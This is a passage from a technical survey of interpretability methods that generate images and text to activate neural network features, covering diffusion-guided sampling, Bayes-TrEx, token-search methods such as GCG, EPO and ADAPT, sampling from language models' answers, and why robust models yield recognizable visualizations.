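Nobody can list every natural image and multiply its frequency by exp(βs). Zhou and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model as a stand-in for p, and push its output toward the feature as it removes noise. They call the method EnergyDPS. Each step works as follows:

1. Use the diffusion model to predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
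2. Run this prediction through the network under study and record the feature's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy image.
4. Remove some noise in the ordinary way, then add a multiple of the gradient, with β controlling its size.

Repeating the whole process from fresh noise gives a new sample. The method needs no text prompt and no training for each feature.

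EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. A half-finished image could turn into many different finished ones, and exact sampling would require averaging exp(βs) over all of them, but EnergyDPS evaluates the feature on a single prediction. If a noisy image could become either an empty court or a court with a ball, the prediction may be a blur of the two, and the feature's activation on that blur may be a poor guide to its activation on either image. Another method learns the correct adjustment, but it needs a separate training run for each feature and value of β, which is impractical for thousands of features. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the push whenever the activation passed a set limit, which is sensible but departs further from the formula.

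EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer were compared on 100 randomly chosen SAE features from a middle layer of DINOv3. EnergyDPS did best on both measures of image quality used in the test with faces. On the first, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On the second, it scored 6.78, barely above DiffExplainer's 6.75 but well above MACO's 4.49.

In a blinded test, four people and two AI models saw four images at a time, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear the shared theme was from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the people's averages for it ranged from 2.3 to 3.6, and one person rated MACO almost as highly (2.8 compared with 2.9). The raters' descriptions also agreed with one another slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. These results show that EnergyDPS images share a visible theme, but not that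 the feature responds to that theme. The test also left out dataset examples, the most obvious alternative.

A more basic problem with using these results as evidence for the theory is that the experiments tested representative sampling only at an extreme level of activation. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues tuned every method to reach roughly the activation of the top four photographs in the dataset, which was around 16. One feature averaged only 0.001 on images that the diffusion model generated without any push. The experiments therefore mainly show that the method makes good extreme examples.

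Zhou and colleagues generated images for a single feature and arranged them by how strongly they activated it. The weaker images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings and often no clear ball. The strongest all contained an obvious tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who looked only at the strongest images would have missed the courts. It is unclear how many features change in this way.

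EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an H100 data-centre graphics card, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass through the photographs can record the top examples for every feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior made of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model also responds to.

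### Bayes-TrEx: choosing the confidence

A classifier's mistakes and uncertain cases can be as informative as the images it scores highest. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) samples images for which a classifier's confidence is close to any chosen value. With a digit classifier, a user could request images it labels as a 4 with near certainty, or images it rates as equally likely to be a 1 or a 7.

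Images that match a chosen confidence exactly are too rare to find by chance, so Bayes-TrEx accepts near misses. For a target confidence of t in one class, it samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−(f(x) − t)² / 2σ²)

where f(x) is the classifier's confidence and σ is 0.05. If t is 1, an image with a confidence of 0.95 keeps 61% of its weight, one with 0.90 keeps 14%, and one with 0.80 keeps almost none. The tilted distribution always gives more weight to a higher score, whereas this one favours scores near the target on either side.

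The sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through the possible images and spend more time where q is high. In the simplest version, the program makes a small random change to the current image and accepts the change if q rises. If q falls to a third of its value, for example, the program accepts the change with a probability of one third. The changes apply to a short description of the image instead of its pixels. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders, the description lists the objects and their positions. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the description is five numbers that an image generator turns into a picture.

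The ambiguous images that Bayes-TrEx generated covered far more pairs of classes than those in the test sets. For MNIST, it found images ambiguous between two digits for 38 of the 45 possible pairs. The 10,000 test images included only 12 ambiguous ones, which covered ten pairs. For Fashion-MNIST, Bayes-TrEx covered 28 pairs and the test set covered 12.

These successes depended on the generator. Booth and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which tends to make blurry images. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose images are sharper and closer to the real data, the sampler rarely found ambiguous images. Either the sampler had trouble with the GAN, or the classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions for sharp images. To test this, they trained another classifier to split its predictions between two answers for every digit, and the sampler then succeeded with the same GAN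 for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the original classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions for sharp images. This is plausible, but the test was easy because ambiguous images were so common that the sampler hardly had to search. If they are right, many of the ambiguous examples from the variational autoencoder reflect its blur and aren't typical of real handwriting.

Booth and colleagues find confident errors by removing a class from the generator. If a CLEVR scene can't contain cubes, any scene in which the classifier confidently detects one is a mistake. For one scene of three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier's confidence that there was exactly one cube was 93.5%. When they removed a shiny red cylinder at the front, it dropped to 29%. For the digits, they trained GANs with one digit missing and found that the classifier labeled some thin 8s as 1s. The Fashion-MNIST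 classifier labeled some chunky shoes as bags.

The test sets were a poor source of confident errors. The MNIST classifier confidently disagreed with the label on 84 test images, but when Booth and colleagues checked them by hand, 60 had the wrong label. About half of the Fashion-MNIST cases they checked had the same problem. None of the 15,000 CLEVR test images made the classifier wrongly see two cylinders with high confidence. Bayes-TrEx generated some that did, but the target was hard, and the average confidence across its samples was only 55%.

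Bayes-TrEx can also compare models. Booth and colleagues trained two classifiers on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. They also trained one of them on unlabeled handwritten digits. That model was more accurate overall, at 71% compared with 61%, but less accurate when each model was tested on 100 images it was highly confident about, at 72% compared with 80%. They take this as a sign of overconfidence, but with 100 images per model, an eight-point gap could easily be chance.

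The method works only with short codes, which rules out most modern image generators. It also has no reliable way to tell when the sampler has run long enough. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 samples for CLEVR and 2,000 for the others, which took half an hour to just over an hour per target. They warn that finding no bad examples doesn't mean a model has none.

### Searching without gradients

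A researcher who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs has no gradients to follow. Some models, such as random forests (collections of decision trees), have no useful gradients. The random changes used in the CLEVR experiments work without gradients, as does evolutionary search.

Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, start with 50 random codes for an image generator. They run the resulting images through the model, keep the ten codes whose images get predicted probabilities closest to the target, and make two altered copies of each code. They then keep the best ten of the old and new codes, and repeat the copying and selection until all ten are close enough. Each alteration combines a random change, weighted 70%, with the change that produced the parent, weighted 30%, because a direction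 that has just helped will often help again.

They tested the method on a classifier of facial expressions, running each search 1,000 times until the classifier was more than 95% confident:

| Method | Successful runs | Average number of model calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolutionary search | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolutionary search with reused changes | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

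The evolutionary search surprisingly beat gradient descent without using gradients, partly because of how the two were compared. The evolutionary search starts from 50 points and can test many images at once, while gradient descent starts from one. The gradient method also optimized probabilities, and Barbalau and colleagues saw its gradients shrink from about 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ within five steps. Optimizing logits might have avoided much of this. The result shows that working without a model's weights is no great obstacle when a good generator is available, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless.

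Evolutionary search doesn't replace sampling, however. The ten surviving codes may all descend from one lucky start, and the program selects them only for how well they match the target. How often such images occur affects the selection only through the generator.

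## Generating text that activates a language model's features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts which token comes next. Its layers contain neurons and SAE features, as an image classifier's do, so we can look for the text that most activates one of them. Gradient ascent is hard to apply to text because it changes its input in small steps, and there are no intermediate steps between one token and another.

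### Why gradient ascent fails on text

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it learned for that token. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, each embedding has 5,120 numbers. A search can follow the gradient through the space of possible embeddings, but almost every point it reaches lies between the embeddings of real tokens and doesn't correspond to any text.

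Suppose embeddings had only one number, with "cat" at 1, "pet" at 2 and "dog" at 4, and a feature's activation at position e were 4e − e². At "cat", the activation is 3 and the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves to 1.2, where there is no token, and rounding to the nearest one gives "cat" again. We could instead use the slope to estimate the effect of replacing "cat" with another token, which gives a gain of 2 for "pet" and 6 for "dog". But "pet" actually raises the activation by 1 and "dog" lowers it by 3, because the slope at "cat" gives a good estimate only for positions close to it.

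Rounding an optimized embedding to the nearest token can lose most of the activation, even after many optimization steps. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier experiments on BERT in which this happened. Successful methods search among actual tokens.

### Swapping tokens and growing prompts

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the slopes only to make a shortlist:

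1. Start with a prompt, often made of random tokens.
2. Run one backward pass to estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at each position.
3. Keep the few hundred tokens with the best estimates, and make several dozen copies of the prompt, each with one random swap from this shortlist.
4. Run every copy through the model, keep the one that activates the feature most, and go back to step 2.

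Step 4 catches bad estimates like the one for "dog", but a good swap that doesn't make the shortlist never gets a test.

Beam search doesn't use gradients. One version, BEAST, keeps a set of promising prompts and extends each with tokens to which the model assigns a high probability of coming next. With 128 prompts and 32 extensions each, it tests 4,096 candidates and keeps the best 128, then adds another token. This is fast, but it can't revise earlier words. If a feature responds only to the word "foo", the search may end in "foo foo foo" even though a better context before a single "foo" would have raised the activation further.

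### EPO: trading activation against fluency

GCG's prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed, adds a penalty for unlikely text:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

Here f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Twelve-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat values below about 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

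The best value of λ varies between features, so EPO uses several at once. It keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10, and makes 32 altered copies of each with GCG's shortlist. For each λ, EPO then selects the copy that scores best out of all 256, so a prompt found using one λ can also be selected for another. Because the search often gets stuck, EPO discards all but one prompt every 30 rounds and builds the set up again. After 300 rounds, the user has prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

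These are some of the prompts it produced for one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B:

| Generated prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if | 6.29 | 3.49 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

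The topics have nothing in common, but every prompt ends with a phrase that introduces an example, so a reader can infer that the neuron detects such phrases. The third prompt shows that the spelling needn't be exact. In other runs, the neuron also responded to "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". Whether the first or last prompt scores higher on the objective depends on λ. The last has 2.79 more activation but also 4.20 more cross-entropy, so the first, which is more fluent, scores higher once λ exceeds 2.79/4.20, or about 0.66.

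Some prompts combine several of these phrases, as in "(ie example, if", which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from each. People don't normally write like this, so a dataset would contain few examples of such combinations.

However, the label "example phrases" holds only for strong activations. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron, at values up to 5. A single run could also miss the pattern, since the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. For a neuron in layer 3, even the strongest prompts were a mixture of list numbers, words such as "modules", and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what the neuron did.

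In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024), Shabalin, Tan and colleagues applied a modified EPO to SAE features in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The generated prompts mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested, but for one Gemma feature that had seemed to respond to prohibitions, the prompts were largely about meetings. The researchers concluded that their first reading of that feature was probably wrong.

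Shabalin and colleagues also found artifacts. A prompt for a feature that responds to repeated tokens contained "shenan", the start of "shenanigans", only once. They suspect that the search selected this token because the feature makes the model more likely to write it, even though the token doesn't activate the feature. Their choice of target may have contributed, since they maximized alignment with the feature's direction in the autoencoder's decoder, but the encoder determines when the feature is active.

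### ADAPT: combining the searches

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared GCG, BEAST and EPO on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, and they often failed on different features. ADAPT combines the two:

1. Run three separate beam searches from single tokens. Unlike BEAST, these can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt.
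2. Keep ten of the resulting prompts, in three groups that correspond to the three searches.
3. In each round, make 32 altered copies of each prompt, either with GCG's shortlist or by swapping in tokens that the model considers likely at that position. The program chooses between the two methods at random.
4. Reserve places for the best prompts in each group, and give the remaining places to the copies that improve most on their group's previous best. Repeat for 25 rounds.

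Keeping the groups apart stops ten minor variations of one prompt from displacing other prompts. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, which is weak at first and grows later in the run.

The test used 486 features, 81 from each of six layers spread through the model. Cardoso and colleagues chose features that vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a longer passage. For each generated prompt, they divided the feature's activation by its activation on the strongest dataset example, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the feature more strongly than any dataset example did. They also recorded where the prompt would rank among the top 15 dataset examples.

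| ADAPT compared with | Features on which ADAPT reached a higher activation |
|---|---|
| GCG | 70.4% |
| BEAST | 84.0% |
| EPO | 78.6% |

Its average ratio matched or exceeded those of the other methods in every layer. EPO's result needs careful interpretation because the comparison measured only activation, while much of EPO's search is for fluent alternatives. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds here, instead of the original 300.

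Cardoso and colleagues then examined GCG's gradient estimate on 50 features. They made new swaps at many points in earlier runs and checked how the gradient had ranked those that raised the activation. Among swaps from GCG's own shortlist, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, though the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Among swaps drawn from the model's predictions, many helpful ones had very poor gradient ranks, and most of these were punctuation or formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore useful for finding an occasional big improvement, but a search that relies on it alone will miss many good swaps.

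Results also depend heavily on chance. On a set of 50 mostly difficult features, GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the dataset maximum. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

### Whether fluency helps the reader

A prompt that strongly activates a feature helps explain that feature only if people can understand the prompt. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the ADAPT paper, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For each feature, they saw one prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. The raters agreed moderately (Krippendorff's α = 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

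For plain GCG, readability rose with the activation ratio (r = 0.645), and the great majority of prompts that beat the dataset's activations were readable. Adding the fluency penalty didn't clearly change the readability ratings. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly more readable than the others. In a separate test with penalties from 0.3 to 9, stronger penalties lowered the activations that GCG reached, so the penalty didn't help the search escape poor solutions either.

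The raters had already read an explanation of each feature and seen its dataset examples, so the scores measure how well people recognize a pattern they already know, which is easier than working one out from the prompt. The correlation is also across different features. A feature that responds to one common word may be both easy to activate and easy to recognize. If so, raising a harder feature's activation wouldn't necessarily make its prompt clearer. Ten of the 60 features were chosen because their ratios were above 1, which may also have strengthened the correlation.

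*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) argues instead for fluent prompts, which it says are more likely to occur in real use, reveal more about the underlying mechanism, and represent patterns that generalize better. Its benchmark measures the highest activation a method reaches with text whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. To check cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from a related story-editing task. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy.

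Two extensions of EPO were tested on 102 features from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for natural-sounding variations. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and rewrites the rest using LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Both can change several tokens at once, while EPO swaps only one at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, for example, changing either one alone may produce nonsense.

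| Method | Average activation relative to the strongest dataset example |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o, given a description and dataset examples | 0.45 |

Inpainting reached a higher activation than EPO on 60% of features and a lower one on 37%. EPO-Assist was higher than EPO on 57% and lower on 38%, an advantage small enough that it could be due to chance. All three versions of EPO beat the dataset examples on at least about 95% of features.

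Some of these prompts also corrected existing explanations. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but in the searches, famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The published description of another feature misled GPT-4o, but the generated prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63% in the ADAPT study. The results differ partly because the studies ran and scored GCG differently. ContextBench runs GCG on one prompt at a time and excludes most of the output as too garbled, whereas the ADAPT study accepted any text and took the best of six GCG prompts.

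The disagreement about fluency is also partly about goals. Testing whether ordinary users could trigger a feature requires text those users might write, but "Avengers" in the middle of nonsense can be just as informative for labeling the feature. ContextBench shows that fluent prompts can activate features strongly, but it didn't test whether they help people understand features better. The ADAPT study did test readability, though with only one penalty weight, and ADAPT's own late penalty may have contributed to its higher ratings. On present evidence, fluency is worth requiring for questions about realistic text and optional for questions only about what a feature detects. The cross-entropy limit doesn't guarantee readable text. At the upper limit of 9, the model gives each token a typical probability of one in 8,100, compared with about one in 40 for the Pile excerpts.

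### Cost and coverage compared with dataset search

EPO took about 200 seconds per run on Pythia-12B, and the methods in the ADAPT study took about 80 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, each on one professional graphics card. That is quick for one feature, but an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features, which would take about 15 days at 80 seconds each. By contrast, one pass through a dataset can cover every feature at once, as with images.

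The gap grows with the number of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Searching for text for every feature, at 80 seconds each, would take one card 86 years, even if the larger model were no slower to run. They had too many features to inspect, so they mostly looked for interesting ones by giving the model a relevant phrase and seeing which features responded. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the features that responded most strongly were those for that landmark, the word "bridge" in several languages, and famous sights in general. A search like ADAPT makes sense after this step, for the few features that someone wants to study closely.

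Generating text also makes sense for targets that no dataset search covers, such as a new direction or a combination of features. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets. The result included "Stark magnet", which combines a Marvel hero's surname with the word "magnet".

Generating prompts can find rare triggers such as "exmaple", which a dataset search would find only in a large collection of text. But generated prompts don't always beat dataset examples when the text has to be natural. Thompson and colleagues tried to align Pythia-12B's activations with 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO did best without restrictions, but when its prompts had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6, a search of 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better. This doesn't contradict the ContextBench results, because random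 directions may behave differently from SAE features and ContextBench used a looser limit.

### Larger models

The results for Pythia-12B show that these searches can work on a model several times the size of Gemma 2 2B. A search over discrete tokens can get stuck in the same way on a larger model, so mixing gradients with the model's own predictions will probably still help. It will take more compute, because every candidate requires a run of the model. However, ADAPT's winning margins and readability ratings come from one small model, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentages on others. ContextBench has added features from Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 205, but its detailed results cover only the 102 from Gemma.

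Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, ran EPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. To find prompts that reduce a tendency such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), they searched for text whose activations pointed away from that tendency's direction. The search worked, but the most effective prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. Starting from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. This is evidence that the optimization carries over to models of this size, but not that people can learn what a feature means from the prompts it produces.

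Work on still larger models has mostly described features in words instead of generating text that activates them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this for features in models up to Gemma 2 27B. A description is easier to read than a garbled prompt, but someone still has to check that text matching it activates the feature.

### Drawing typical examples from a model's answers

All of these searches need a model's internal activations, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide. Researchers can still learn from a model's answers alone what it treats as typical of a category, but not which part of the model is responsible.

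Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They gave GPT-4 two colours as numerical codes and asked which better matched an object, such as a strawberry. The chosen colour then competed against a new one, usually a slight variation, and this continued for 500 rounds. If p(x) measures how typical colour x is, the method assumes that GPT-4 switches from x to a new colour x′ with probability

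A = p(x′) / [p(x) + p(x′)]

In the long run, the rate of moves from x to x′ is then proportional to p(x)p(x′) / [p(x) + p(x′)]. This expression is symmetric in x and x′, so moves in the two directions balance, and the sequence visits each colour in proportion to p. If red is twice as typical as orange, GPT-4 should choose red over orange two thirds of the time. If it always chooses red, the sequence never returns to orange, and the sampler becomes another search for the maximum. The spread of the samples therefore depends on how consistently GPT-4 chooses the more typical colour, as well as on which colours it treats as typical.

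Zhu and colleagues compared the samples with colours chosen by people. For four of six objects, this method came closer to the human results than the alternatives, which included asking GPT-4 for a colour. But its distances from them for those four objects were still between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Some of this distance probably comes from dividing a few hundred samples among 1,800 colour bins. The comparison is also an indirect test, because the method could correctly recover the colours GPT-4 associates with a strawberry even if people associate different ones.

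*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) applies a related idea to descriptions with several parts. For example, a model that describes a cat's breed, coat, age and daily hours of sleep in one pass may give different answers depending on the order of the attributes. The paper's method removes one attribute at random, shows the model the other three in random order, and has it fill in the missing one. Repeating this many times produces a series of cat descriptions that no single order determines.

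One test of the approach used a case with a known answer, drawing whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability. When Llama 3.1 8B produced one number at a time, it strongly favoured some of them. When it wrote a long list, the numbers were spread more evenly overall, but later numbers depended on earlier ones. Replacing numbers within a set of 16 reduced both the bias and the dependence. A version of the model trained to follow instructions remained biased, so the method can't remove a preference that appears in every answer. The model's answers may also be inconsistent with any single distribution, in which case the samples are a compromise among those answers.

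*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used the two-way choice with images to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. An image generator had ten sliders for each subject, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses" for faces. In each round, the model saw two pictures that differed on one slider and chose the one that better matched a word such as "trustworthy". Each model completed ten sequences of 2,000 rounds for each word.

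Averaged over the four models, glasses were the strongest cue for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and smiling was the strongest for "fun" and "trustworthy". On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude's typical "trustworthy" face had a glasses setting of 0.28. All four models put the slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Asking the models to rate pictures from 1 to 10 gave flatter results, but there is no independent way to tell which method is more accurate.

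These samples show what a model prefers among the available pictures. The sampler is equally likely to propose any slider setting, however rare such a face is in reality. Cherep and colleagues picked the ten sliders by hand from 64 that a program had found and labelled. The sampling can't reveal a cue that none of the ten sliders controls, and if a slider changes more than its label suggests, a preference for one thing could look like a preference for another.

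## Why some models produce recognizable images and others do not

The same search can produce a clear image from one model and static from another. Static may mean that the search failed, or that it succeeded and the model responds strongly to patterns people can't recognize. The image alone may not show which of these happened.

### Checking whether the search worked

The first thing to check is the activation. If it is no higher than for ordinary photographs, the search probably failed. If it is much higher and the image is still meaningless, the model does respond to that image. In feature inversion, the equivalent check is how closely the image reproduces the recorded activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied a strict version of this check in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They required the match to be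 much better than the match between random pairs of training images on three separate measures, and they required the model to give the generated image the same label as the original.

Running the same method on several models also helps show whether a failure comes from the method or the model. If every model produces static, the problem is probably the method. If some produce clear images, the method can work, although its settings may suit some models better than others. For example, *Readout Representation* applied one reconstruction method to several models, and with CLIP the results were unstable and often a single flat colour. A flat image is very unlikely to reproduce CLIP's response to a detailed photograph, so the search appears to have failed. Other methods have produced detailed images from CLIP.

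### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. This makes the model robust, meaning that changes too small for people to notice rarely alter its output.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared robust and standard versions of ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They changed the pixels of one photograph until its activations in the layer before the classification layer matched those of a second photograph. With the robust network, the picture came to resemble the second photograph, but with the standard network it often still looked like the first, even though the activations matched closely.

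They then limited how much the pixels could change. A small change was still enough to make the standard network's activations match the target, but the robust network's activations could match it only when the limit was much larger than the alterations used in training. The training had therefore changed more than the network's response to tiny alterations.

Engstrom and colleagues also maximized the activation of single units without any regularizer. For the standard network, the search succeeded in producing high activations, but the images looked meaningless. For the robust network, it produced recognizable patterns, such as stripes, and each unit's pattern was the same whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. The test photographs that most activated each unit contained the same patterns. The researchers compared examples by eye and did not formally test what people recognized.

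In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) produced varied and fairly realistic images of ImageNet classes by raising a class score on one robust ResNet-50, even though the network classified only 45% of photographs correctly. The search had no smoothing penalty, but it did have a mild prior, because each run started from a random blur with the typical colours and layout of the class and had to stay within a fixed distance of that blur.

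These images beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on a measure that rewards confident predictions from another classifier (259 compared with 233). They did much worse on FID, where lower is better (36.0 compared with 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues' explanation is that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. If so, even these recognizable images may contain invisible patterns that raise their score on the first measure.

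A robust model can also rely on the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues used one type of robust classifier to turn horses into zebras, the search changed the background instead of the animal, and the clear image helped expose the problem. They suggest that a classifier with such a simple task can succeed by using the background.

### Why robustness might help

Engstrom and colleagues argue that adversarial training acts as a prior on the model instead of on the search. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, and a model trained to ignore them too is more likely to use the features people use.

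In the linear example used earlier to explain noise, an adversary who can change every input by 0.05 can move the score by 5 through the noise pixels, but by only 0.15 through the two meaningful inputs. Adversarial training therefore strongly penalizes large noise weights. Since the best image for a linear unit is a copy of its weights, the noise fades from the image as those weights shrink, even though the search is unchanged.

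Deep networks are more complicated, and researchers disagree about the mechanism. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts the view that robust models learn more high-level features with the view that their gradients stay closer to the ways in which real images vary. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed and tested a version of the gradient explanation. They picture realistic images as a surface within the space of all possible images. Any small change to a photograph has a part along this surface, such as a slightly longer ear, and a part that leaves it, such as static. The gradient g splits in the same way:

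‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²

Training for robustness tends to shrink both parts of the gradient. The classifier needs g_on to tell a cat from a dog, but g_off doesn't help it classify real photographs, so training can shrink g_off with little loss of accuracy. The remaining gradient points mostly toward realistic changes, so a search that follows it should produce a recognizable image.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small ResNet18 classifiers, which they made more robust with methods including adversarial training, a penalty on the size of the gradient, and averaging the output over noisy copies of the image. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that moved an image off the surface of realistic images, while their sensitivity to realistic changes stayed about the same. Their gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, which point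 toward more realistic images. With too much robustness, the networks stopped responding to realistic changes as well, their accuracy fell sharply, and their gradients became less realistic again.

These results fit the explanation well, but they are correlations, and the surface is an estimate from another network. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training affects the two parts of the gradient so differently.

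### Model metamers

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that both appear yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound. Feather and colleagues used model metamers to ask whether networks ignore the same differences that people do:

1. Run feature inversion on a natural image at one layer, starting from white noise, with no prior or smoothing.
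2. Discard any result that fails the checks described above.
3. Show the image briefly to people, who choose among 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane.

In a feedforward network, a generated image that closely matches the original's activations at one layer also matches them at every later layer, so the network's final output stays the same. If people ignored everything the network ignores, they would also recognize the generated image.

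Feather and colleagues tested ten standard image classifiers, with about 20 participants in each experiment. For most models, people could fully recognize metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell through the later layers and was near chance by the last ones (about 6% with 16 choices). The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same pattern, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

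Differences in how well the search worked don't explain why people recognized some metamers and not others. The correlations between each metamer's activations and those of its original were generally close to 1, and the small differences in how well they matched didn't predict recognition.

Feather and colleagues also tested several changes to the image models:

| Change to the model | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
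|---|---|
| Training on much larger datasets | Still near chance in the last layers |
| Training without labels | Better in some middle layers, still close to chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training with random alterations | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Much better, but late layers still not fully recognizable |
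| Filtering out fine detail before the network shrinks its grid | Much better in middle layers, little change at the end |

The random alterations were the same size as the adversarial ones, so exposure to altered images isn't enough to make a model produce recognizable images. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Srinivas and colleagues that averaging over noise improves gradients. The amount and use of noise differed, and a realistic gradient at a photograph doesn't guarantee a recognizable image after thousands of steps from white noise.

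More robust models didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Robustness and recognizability were correlated across 26 image models (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained models scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was weak and could have been due to chance (ρ = 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were about equally robust, yet people recognized the metamers of one much better. Adversarial training helps make metamers recognizable, but robustness alone doesn't fully explain why.

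Another change to training can make inversions clearer. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, gave a classifier an extra "garbage" class, which at first contained only noise. After each round of training, a generator inverted the classifier, and any images the classifier was too uncertain about were added to the garbage class for the next round. Over time the inversions changed from noise into recognizable examples of each class. However, this method directly trains the classifier to reject its own bad inversions, and its main results come from small pictures of digits and clothing.

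Feather and colleagues then showed each model's metamers to the other models. Other models generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of the image models, people and other models largely recognized the same metamers. Much of what looks like noise to people is therefore specific to one network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks.

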